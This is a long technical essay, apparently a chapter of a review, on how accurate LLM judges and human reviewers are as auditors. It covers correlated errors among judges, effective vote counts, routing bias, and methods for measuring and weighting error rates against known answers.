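Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched the human labels in the proof corpus 90.8 percent of the time. Most of those labels come from just one grader each, and graders err about 5 percent of the time. If the labels in this test have the same error rate, about half of GPT-5's apparent mistakes are label errors, and its own error rate is also close to 5 percent.

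| Items | Agreement between people | Agreement of LLM with people | Implied human error | Implied LLM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture answers | 90.9% | 89.4%, with a consensus | 5% | 10% |
| Competition proofs | 90.4% | 90.8%, mostly with one grader | 5% | 5% |
| Brazilian exam answers | 94.5% | 88.3%, with one reviewer | 3% | 9% |

All the implied rates rest on the assumption that mistakes are independent. The exam answers come from *BLUEX v2*, where the judge typically erred by accepting an answer that the reviewers had rejected.

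A standard built from the reviewers' own verdicts favours those reviewers. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers and then settled their differences. The best LLM graders correlated with the settled grades at least as well as the experts had correlated with each other. The researchers point out that each expert was closer still to the settled grades, which came from the experts' own work. Neither comparison is fair, because the second favours the experts and the first favours the LLMs, which were measured against a cleaner standard than one expert's raw grades.

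*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how experts and LLM judges scored solutions by real students. The experts gave credit only for the milestones in the rubric, while the LLM judges were more forgiving when an answer looked plausible or ended correctly. In two of the published cases, the judge named the student's main error and still gave too high a score. The study used the experts' scores as the standard, so it doesn't measure how often the experts were wrong.

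*Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures how closely LLM judges resemble human annotators, rather than their accuracy. The annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other, and the LLM judges that the researchers class as human-like scored between 0.78 and 0.82. A judge at the top of that range reproduces human opinion very well, including any mistakes the annotators share.

Recchia and colleagues come closer to an independent standard. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treating correct items as the ones to find. The experts scored slightly higher than the best of eight models on four of six tasks: Python programs (0.984 against 0.981), law (0.907 against 0.901), Lojban (0.921 against 0.903) and surgery (0.940 against 0.936). All four gaps could be due to chance, and on Lojban and surgery the experts judged only a sample of the sentences. The best model was well ahead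 on arguments about programs (0.970 against 0.890) and far ahead on the medical questions (0.937 against 0.548). Those questions and their answer key had been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training. The differences in national practice also explain some of the doctors' lower score.

The result that most strongly favours LLMs over human reviewers is also the weakest. Shin took 15 records of debates between AI models in which the reasoning was supposedly unfaithful to the evidence. The human raters identified none of them, while six LLMs identified 6 on average and the best, Llama-3-70B, identified 9. But nobody had established that the records were unfaithful. Shin's own theorem predicted that they would be, so the test measures agreement with that prediction. The set also contained no faithful records, so an auditor who rejected everything would have scored 15 out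 of 15. The human score of zero must be the raters' collective verdict, at least for any records from the Korean set, because one rater there flagged every record.

### TRUST's human study

Huang and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which 15 computer science PhD students audited two models' reasoning traces for 10 school maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows F1 and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better.

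| Auditors | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Six single LLMs | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.89 |
| Human reviewers alone | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| TRUST, all auditor types combined | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| TRUST with simpler ways of splitting the trace | 0.40 | 0.49 |

People did better than every individual LLM, the reverse of what TRUST assumes. If the auditors gave only pass-or-fail votes, the Brier score equals the share of wrong votes. The students' error rate would then be 34 percent, close to the assumed 30, while the LLMs' would be at least 49 percent, about ten times the assumed 5. This reading is uncertain, because LLaMA-3B's scores of 0.30 and 0.89 can't both come from pass-or-fail votes on the same traces.

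The study is far too small to establish either rate. All 15 students judged the same 10 problems, so one confusing problem could affect a tenth of the votes. A reviewer who can't tell correct traces from incorrect ones can also get a high F1. If 70 percent of the traces were correct and F1 measured how well auditors found them, someone who passed every trace would score 0.82, higher than the students. The LLMs were the same six small models as in TRUST's other experiments, and each audited whole traces.

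Huang and colleagues (2026) state that human studies "validate the design", citing the scores of 0.89 and 0.074. But that result depends on how the traces are split. When the researchers split them by sentence count or at random in the same experiment, TRUST's F1 fell to 0.40, well below that of people working alone.

### Sending the hard items to people

Even accurately measured error rates can rank two types of auditor in the wrong order if each type handles different work. TRUST sends simple items to programs and complex ones to human experts, and many evaluation teams do something similar because people are slow and expensive. The human error rate is then measured on harder items than the programs' rate.

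In an invented example, people are more accurate than an LLM judge on both easy and hard items. On easy items, people err 2 percent of the time and the LLM errs 3 percent. On hard items, people err 37 percent of the time and the LLM errs 43 percent. A team sends most easy items to the LLM and most hard items to people.

| | LLM judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items: errors / items | 57 / 1,900 (3%) | 2 / 100 (2%) |
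| Hard items: errors / items | 43 / 100 (43%) | 148 / 400 (37%) |
| All items: errors / items | 100 / 2,000 (5%) | 150 / 500 (30%) |

The totals equal TRUST's figures of 5 and 30 percent. If people and the LLM swapped workloads, people would err on 3.75 percent of the LLM's items, and the LLM would err on 35 percent of the people's items.

A person's vote deserves more weight than an LLM judge's on easy items (3.89 against 3.48) and almost twice as much on hard ones (0.53 against 0.28). Voting weights based on the totals would be badly wrong, because they let one LLM judge outvote three people, as the first section showed.

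Routing can also change the measured error rate even when no reviewer gets better or worse. Huang and colleagues propose that LLM judges take over the simpler human items when the queue for human reviewers grows too long. Human error rates would then rise whenever the system was busy, because humans would be left with the harder items.

What TRUST's reviewers receive determines how much of its 30 percent error rate this could explain. The published examples don't fit the plan very well. In one, about a baker saving up for a cash register, the system assigns people two items, the problem statement and a recheck of the arithmetic, and labels both low in complexity. A competent adult should not get 30 percent of such items wrong.

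Measured error rates for human reviewers run from about 1 to over 40 percent, so a 30 percent rate doesn't describe reviewers in general. It can describe a particular group doing a particular job, such as experts reviewing a hard and mostly faulty set of items, or a pool of paid reviewers in which many guess. The experts in the FindTheFlaws datasets would err 30 percent of the time if seven in ten items were selected medical answers and the rest were Python programs.

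To compare people with LLM judges fairly, a team has to give both the same items, the same context and the same option to abstain. It also has to score both against verdicts that neither helped to set, and report false accepts and false rejects separately for easy and hard items. If the team normally routes items by difficulty, it can swap a random sample of items between people and LLM judges to see whether people make more mistakes or just get harder items.

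## Mistakes that auditors share

Most of the voting formulas assume that auditors make mistakes on the same items no more often than would happen by chance. Even careful measurement of each auditor's error rates does not show whether this is true.

### Conditional independence

Suppose two LLM judges, A and B, each pass 10 percent of wrong items. Out of 1,000 wrong items, A passes 100. If the judges' mistakes are conditionally independent, B passes 10 of those 100, the same share as among the other 900. If both judges tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, B might pass 50 of the 100. Five times as many wrong items would then get past both judges, but testing each judge separately wouldn't reveal this because B's false accept rate would still be 10 percent.

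Measuring shared mistakes requires comparing auditors' votes on items with the same true verdict. On a mix of correct and wrong items, two good auditors mostly agree because both are right, and that agreement is harmless.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two auditors with error rates e₁ and e₂ are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ · √( e₁(1−e₁) · e₂(1−e₂) )

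The correlation between two auditors' errors, φ, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both auditors are wrong on exactly the same items. If one auditor is wrong on 10 percent of items and the other on 5 percent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of items when their errors are independent and on 5 percent when their errors overlap as much as possible.

When two of TRUST's LLM judges are each wrong 5 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.391 between their errors raises the chance that both are wrong from 0.25 to 2.1 percent. If half of all items are correct, an item that both judges pass then has a 2.2 percent chance of being wrong, instead of 0.3 percent.

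Several formulas from the first section fail without conditional independence:

- Condorcet's sum and TRUST's pass probability for an item, which multiply the auditors' error rates together
- the exponential bound on the error of a large committee
- the addition of log-odds weights, which counts the same evidence twice when two auditors share a mistake
- the calculations for a whole trace, if one misunderstanding affects the verdicts on several steps

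Each auditor's own error rates are unaffected, and so is the average number of items that a single auditor will get wrong.

Shared mistakes raise the error rate most where formulas that assume independence predict almost no errors. If five LLM judges err independently, a panel that requires four votes to pass an item passes about 3 wrong items in 100,000. If the judges instead cast a single shared vote on 39.1 percent of items and vote independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.391, the panel passes about 2 percent of wrong items, roughly 650 times as many. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot lower that rate below about 2 percent.

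### Where shared mistakes come from

Some items are hard for every auditor of a given type. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked four AI models and 136 people to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the generated images, compared with an expected 9.9 percent if they had erred independently. Much of the excess arose because the models caught most images from two of the six image generators and few from the strongest. If the models had erred independently on each generator's images, all four would still have missed about 29 percent.

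Similar training is another likely cause of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. An LLM judge that shares a model's mistake will pass the wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves for this reason.

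A shared rubric can lead auditors to make the same mistakes even when they work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. All of them used the same criteria. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Jev and the LLM judges also scored lower than human raters on six of the seven collections with graded scales. The human raters had followed each collection's original instructions, so the rubric may have left out conventions that they knew.

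A wrong reference answer misleads every auditor that relies on it, whether that auditor is a program, an LLM or a person.

People can adopt an LLM's mistakes if they see its verdict before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers assigned topic labels to quotations. Without help, a majority of five workers chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the share rose to between 81 and 87 percent. All five workers endorsed 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without help and 38 percent when the labels were already filled in. Topic labelling is subjective, so the workers may not have become less accurate, but their votes were no longer independent evidence.

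*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect on questions with known answers. Groups of three people working alone correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw a shortlist of Sonnet's candidate answers got 20.6 percent right. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, groups' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Their overall accuracy rose by two points, so a team that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this drop.

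### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes translates a correlation into a panel size. If k auditors each have error rate e, the share of them who are wrong on an item varies around e. With independent errors, its variance is e(1−e)/k. With an average correlation of φ between pairs, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)φ. A smaller panel of independent auditors would have the same variance if its size were

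effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here.

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
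| no limit | 2.56 |

Reducing the correlation from 0.391 to 0.2 would give nine judges about 3.5 effective votes, more than any number of judges could provide at 0.391. Identical copies of a deterministic program have a correlation of 1, so together they always count as one vote.

A team should calculate φ, the correlation between two judges' errors, separately for correct and wrong items. Suppose two judges never reject a correct item and each independently accepts 40 percent of wrong ones. If half the items are wrong, φ over all items is 0.25, because both judges make all their mistakes on the wrong items. Within each group, however, their errors are independent, so each judge's false accept and false reject rates describe the errors fully.

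### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.391. Its panel had nine LLMs from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as the correct answer.

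Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed on them. Kohli then predicted how an independent panel would perform by simulating each judge's vote separately, using that judge's error pattern at each level. A fourth test used RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
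|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the majority vote of nine judges was 22 points less accurate than predicted and no better than the best single judge. The judges were unanimous on 319 items but wrong on 29 of them (9.1 percent), so their agreement did not prove that a label was correct. Kohli calculates that if the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02 percent of unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

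Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But each change applied to all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

Kohli also tried to close the gap between actual and predicted accuracy by weighting the votes. Weights based on measured accuracy barely helped. A method that estimates error rates from the votes alone (covered in a later section) closed about 11 percent of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that stable methods close at most 11 percent of the gap and that the problem is in the votes rather than the weighting.

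That conclusion is too strong. Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46 percent of the gap on SNLI, 33 percent on AlphaNLI and 41 percent on RewardBench. A team would need items with known answers to find the best judge. Kohli picked it using the same items that measured its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy. Still, on three of the four datasets, part of the loss came from letting weaker judges outvote a stronger one.

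### Four to six human votes

For comparison, Kohli puts simulated human panels at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. For each item, Kohli drew 10 labels at random from the 100 annotators' mix of labels, treating the annotators as interchangeable. If the formula used k = 10, the average correlation between people was 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 between LLMs on the same datasets.

The comparison favours people because it treats their most common label as the right answer, so the human majority is never counted as wrong, even on items where the nine LLMs are. The human figures show that people who disagree with the majority do so in fairly scattered ways. They are not evidence that ten reviewers of a mathematical proof would amount to five independent votes.

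### Limits of the nine-judge study

Using a majority label as truth can also inflate the measured correlation between the LLMs' errors. Suppose two judges err independently on 10 percent of items, and 5 percent of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be right on the mislabelled items but counted as wrong. Their measured correlation would be 0.25, though the true value is zero.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a human majority, gave the lowest number of effective votes. Kohli's simulation also accounts only for items that people find hard, but some items, including some of the generated photographs, are easy for people and hard for every LLM.

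None of the four tasks involves checking a proof or a chain of steps, which is a more serious limitation for a team that audits reasoning. Several of the models are also old; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. Newer models might share fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, which suggests the opposite.

### Stronger and weaker correlations

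Other researchers have measured correlations from 0.25 to above 0.8. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program can grade. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, close to Kohli's figures even though the models were newer and the answers more clear-cut. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 judges on three collections of rated chatbot responses. The highest was on the collection whose reference labels GPT-4 had written. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for three models forecasting real events and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

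| Study | Task | Correlation between LLMs | Ceiling on effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | accepting false claims | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Kohli | language inference, preferences | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Chen | exam and maths questions | 0.38 to 0.46 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | rating chatbot responses | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | safety-related judgments, two models | 0.60 | 1.7 |
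| Tan and colleagues | spotting generated photographs | 0.66 to 0.84 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Gorbett and colleagues found the weakest correlation, 0.25, in a test of 15 open-weight models. They measured it on false claims only, which holds the true verdict fixed, as conditional independence requires. Even at this correlation, nine judges would provide only three effective votes.

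Chen proves that two panels with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations can still differ in how often every member is wrong at once. No vote that picks one of the members' answers can succeed on those items. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but substituting it for k in Condorcet's sum would therefore not give a reliable estimate of accuracy.

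A panel can also be wrong when one of its members is right but outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

### When a weaker human vote adds more

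If LLM judges share mistakes, adding a less accurate person to the panel can help more than adding another LLM. For example, suppose a team has two LLM judges and must choose a third auditor for a panel that decides by majority vote. Of the 1,000 items to be judged, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Each LLM judge errs on 5 percent of the easy items and 70 percent of the hard ones, independently within each group. Its overall error rate is therefore 18 percent, and the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.46. A human reviewer errs on 30 percent of items, easy or hard.

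| Third auditor | Wrong verdicts if all errors were independent | Wrong verdicts when LLMs share the hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Another LLM, 18% error | 8.6% | 16.3% |
| Human, 30% error on every kind of item | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Human, 30% error overall but 60% on hard items | 12.1% | 16.8% |

The third vote matters only on the 160 items where the first two judges disagree, and 84 of those are hard. A third LLM is wrong on 39 percent of these items, compared with its usual 18 percent. The human in the second row is still wrong on 30 percent of them.

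Adding another LLM would be slightly better than adding the reviewer in the third row, even though that reviewer's errors have a correlation of only 0.22 with an LLM's. Tan and colleagues measured higher correlations between people and LLMs, from 0.26 to 0.34, and Shi and colleagues measured 0.41. People can still add a great deal at these correlations if they are about as accurate as the models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time and Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time.

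Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would have been right on 78.0 percent of those items. On the held-out test items, this ceiling was 78.1 to 79.1 percent for people paired with either model and 74.9 percent for Sonnet paired with Gemini.

Reaching that ceiling is difficult. In the invented example, both LLM judges are wrong on 100 items, and the human, who is right on 70 of them, is outvoted every time. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on signals such as the model's stated confidence or how consistently it answered when asked five times. Even the best rule in each of 260 set-ups scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source. An earlier experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), had more success by sending people only the items on which the AI had low confidence. People were right on 71.3 percent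 of those and the AI on 60.5 percent, so the combination beat the AI alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that mixed groups beat groups of strong LLMs when the method selected and weighted members, while a simple average of people and LLMs fell between the two.

### Different model families

The most common remedy is to choose judges from different companies, but its effect is small. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Because the share also depends on each model's own error rate, a more accurate judge from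 the same family can be the better choice.

In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Chen did find that, at equal accuracy, a panel with weakly correlated errors beat one with strongly correlated errors. But company names are a poor guide to this correlation, so a team needs to measure it on its own items.

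### Blind voting

TRUST's sealed votes stop auditors from copying one another. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of labelled text, applies the same idea to people and LLMs by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgment. Visible suggestions strongly affected the crowd workers, so this precaution is worthwhile and takes little effort.

Hiding auditors' votes from each other does not prevent errors that have a common cause. Kohli's nine judges never saw each other's answers, yet together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. Sealing votes also doesn't reveal how each auditor reached a decision. If several human reviewers in a paid network paste the item into the same chatbot, their votes will be nearly identical even though they can't see each other's.

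### Different evidence for each auditor

A more promising approach is to give auditors different grounds for their verdicts. One could compare the answer with a reference, another could solve the problem without seeing the reference, and a program could recompute the arithmetic. A wrong reference answer would then mislead only one of the three. However, each auditor may be less accurate alone, since LLM judges do much better with a reference answer than without one.

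There is little direct evidence for this remedy, but a related method compares the reasons behind votes instead of counting them. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the step where several models' solutions diverge and have another model compare the arguments on each side. This beat majority voting by about 3 points on average across four benchmarks. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the method has nothing to compare when every solution makes the same mistake.

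### TRUST's proposals

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors and that several LLMs may make similar mistakes. They suggest using diverse model families, adding correlation parameters to the item formula, and replacing Hoeffding's inequality with versions for weakly dependent variables. They don't work out any of these or give a value for the correlation.

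Using LLM judges from different model families would probably lower the correlation between their errors by a modest amount. Adding correlation parameters would make the stated guarantees more realistic without making the panel more accurate, and a team would need items with known answers to estimate those parameters. The alternative inequalities suit cases where each auditor's errors depend on those of only a few others. If every LLM judge has the same blind spot, the chance of a wrong majority levels off as the panel grows, and no valid inequality can give an upper bound below that level.

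## Measuring error rates against known answers and keeping them current

Published error rates are only a starting point, because an auditor's rates depend on the items it votes on. A team that wants to use the voting formulas has to measure its own auditors on items whose correct answers are known. Counting the errors is easy, but finding enough wrong items and noticing when the rates have changed takes work.

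### The procedure

1. Write down what a pass means and which unit gets the verdict, such as one reasoning step or a whole answer.
2. Draw items at random from those that the auditors handle in real use.
3. Establish the correct verdict on each item by a stronger method than the auditors use.
4. Have every type of auditor vote on all of these items, without showing them the correct verdicts or each other's votes.
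5. Count false accepts among the wrong items and false rejects among the correct ones, separately for each level of difficulty and each domain. Count missing verdicts on their own.

An error rate measured on one unit does not carry over to another. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitors AI agents in multi-turn transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known fault patterns, but it reports faults per turn, so the paper treats any correction based on the one-fifth figure as a rough illustration. The paper estimates that a proper measurement would require people to label about 200 turns.

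The random sample in step 2 also includes only one answer per problem where possible, because a checker that mishandles one answer to a problem will probably mishandle others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. Those eight answers are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent items by the formula for effective votes.

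The stronger method in step 3 might be a far larger set of tests, or two experts who solve the problem separately and then settle their differences. Even a few mistakes in these verdicts can badly distort the measured false accept rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are correct, but the experts mislabel 16 of those 800 as wrong. An LLM judge whose false accept and false reject rates are both 5 percent passes 10 of the 200 wrong items and about 15 of the 16 mislabelled ones. Its measured false accept rate is then 25 out of 216, or 11.6 percent. Rechecking all 216 items labelled wrong would remove most of this error with modest effort.

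Step 4 prevents an unfair comparison in which human reviewers get the hard items and LLM judges get the easy ones. It also provides the votes a team needs to measure how often its auditors make the same mistakes.

Missing verdicts can be common. One judge in Li's experiments gave a readable verdict on only 227 of 419 items, even after Li revised its prompt. Li recommends reviewing any judge that gives a readable verdict less than 90 percent of the time.

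### How many known items

To estimate an error rate e within a margin of d either way, with 95 percent confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² · e(1−e) / d²

known items. For a rate of 5 percent and a margin of 2 points, n is about 456. For 30 percent and a margin of 5 points, it is about 323. These numbers apply to each true class, because only wrong items can reveal false accepts and only correct items can reveal false rejects.

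Wrong items are usually harder to collect in sufficient numbers than correct ones. If 80 percent of items are correct, a team has to establish the truth on about 2,280 random items to find 456 wrong ones. Altering correct answers or collecting wrong ones from a weaker model is quicker, but can make an auditor look better than it is, since such mistakes tend to be easier to spot than those of the model under test.

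How narrow a margin of error must be depends on the decision. If each voter's false accept and false reject rates are equal, one LLM judge with a 5 percent error rate outvotes three human reviewers with 30 percent error rates, as long as the LLM's true rate is below 7.3 percent. An estimate of 5 percent from 456 items puts that rate between 3 and 7 percent, which is just narrow enough. But with the LLM at 5 percent, the human rate must also be above 27.3 percent, and an estimate of 30 percent from 323 items only puts it between 25 and 35 percent. Narrowing that margin to 2.7 points takes about 1,100 items.

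A different calculation applies when a deterministic program makes no mistakes in a test. If its true error rate is x, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1−x)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when x is about 3/n, so n clean results show only that the rate is probably below 3/n. A hundred clean results support a claim that the rate is under 3 percent, and about 3,000 are needed to support a claim that it is under 0.1 percent. If the claim is about false accepts, all 3,000 items must be ones the program should reject.

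The items with known answers must also resemble those the program will handle. Xin found a checker that accepts off-by-one answers when they are 10,000 or more. That checker would show no errors on a test with only smaller answers, however many items it included.

### From counts to weights

An error rate from a small test is uncertain, and plugging it directly into the log-odds formula ignores this. A judge that gets ten out of ten known items right would receive an infinite weight. Li avoids this by giving a judge that is right on c of n known items the weight

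w = ln( (c+1) / (n−c+1) )

The rule starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating on the test results gives a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is given the counts of successes and failures. Li averages the probability of a vote over this distribution instead of using a single estimate. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts.

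| Known items | Mistakes | Weight from the raw rate | Weight from Li's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 2.40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| 456 | 23 | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| 3,000 | 0 | infinite | 8.01 |

Li's rule uses one error rate per judge, but the same averaging works with two. If an auditor passes x of n₀ wrong items and fails y of n₁ correct ones, its estimated rates become

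a = (x+1)/(n₀+2) and r = (y+1)/(n₁+2)

and the weights are still ln((1−r)/a) for a pass and ln((1−a)/r) for a fail. Take a rule-based checker that fails 83 of 800 correct answers and passes none of 200 wrong ones. The raw counts make its pass decisive. With the adjustment, a pass weighs 5.20, so it outvotes six of TRUST's human reviewers but not seven. The weight of a fail barely moves, from 2.27 to 2.25, because it rests on 83 observed mistakes.

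### Li's test of the rule

Li tried the rule on four collections of paired responses in which the better response was known. The collections contained 350 to 2,985 pairs, and the panels had 38 to 174 LLM judges and reward models. In each of 100 runs, Li learned the weights from a random half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. Li compared the full panel with panels of the 3, 5 or 10 judges that had been most accurate on the half used for learning.

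With the weights alone, small panels did better. On JudgeBench, a collection of 350 pairs, the best three judges were right 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the full panel of 38. The full panel was also overconfident. Its confidence was at least 90 percent on 87 percent of the pairs, but it was right on only 77.7 percent of those. Shared mistakes probably explain much of this, because the rule adds the judges' weights as if their errors were independent.

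Li then added a second step, fitting a curve to correct the panel's stated probabilities, and this reversed the result. Li scored the probabilities by log loss, which is lower when a forecast gives more probability to what turns out to be true. On JudgeBench, the full panel scored 0.016 and the best five judges 0.019. The full panel beat the best three and the best five on all four collections, and Li concludes that teams should calibrate weak judges instead of discarding them.

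The size of the improvement casts doubt on this conclusion. In one version of the experiment, the curve raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1 to 99.9 percent. The curve's only input is the panel's probability, and it leaves the ranking of the pairs almost unchanged, so it cannot identify which verdicts were mistaken. Perhaps the data nearly always coded the correct response as 1, so the fitted curve favored 1 for every pair. The corrected probabilities fit this explanation, since they all lie above 0.8. If the correct response had been coded as 1 only half the time, about half of them should be close to 0.

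Li also reports that log loss drops sharply once the curve has about 30 items with known answers to learn from. A curve could learn to output 1 every time from fewer items than that, so the drop isn't evidence that 30 items are enough to measure an error rate. The weighting rule doesn't depend on the second step.

### Small groups

Separate rates for each difficulty and domain quickly use up the known items. Three levels of difficulty and four domains make 12 groups, and 456 items per true class in each group would come to almost 11,000. A team with fewer items can let each group borrow from the average for its auditor type:

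estimated rate = (x + M·m) / (n + M)

Here x is the number of mistakes on n items in the group, m is the average error rate for the auditor type, and M is the weight given to that average, measured in items. Li's rule is the special case where m is one half and M is 2.

Suppose LLM judges pass 8 percent of wrong items on average, but in contract law they passed 3 of 12, or 25 percent. With M = 45, the estimate for contract law is (3 + 3.6)/57 = 11.6 percent, much closer to the average than to the raw 25 percent. If the judges had passed 30 of 120, the estimate would be 20.4 percent, because the larger sample would get more weight.

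The choice of M depends on how much the groups' true rates differ. If those rates have mean m and standard deviation s, a good choice is M = m(1−m)/s² − 1. A mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 4 points give an M of 45. Some judges vary far more. Gupta and Joshi cite one whose false reject rate rose from 0.6 to 49.0 percent as problems got harder. With a mean of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, M is only 3, so the average is almost no guide to a particular group's rate.

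When calculating s, a team has to leave out the differences that chance alone would produce, or M will be too small. Borrowing can also hide a truly exceptional group, so the team should check the raw counts before accepting an estimate far from them.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

The share of answers that an LLM judge passes is not the share that are correct. Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is. If p is the share that the judge passes, the share that are correct is

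π = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers, with a false accept rate of 30 percent and a false reject rate of 10 percent. The corrected estimate of the share of correct answers is (0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 50 percent. This matches the judge's count, because 500 correct answers would give 450 passes and 500 wrong ones would give 150, for a total of 600.

The denominator, 1 − a − r, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The correction requires J to be above zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as the judge doing better than random guessing. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates of a and r.

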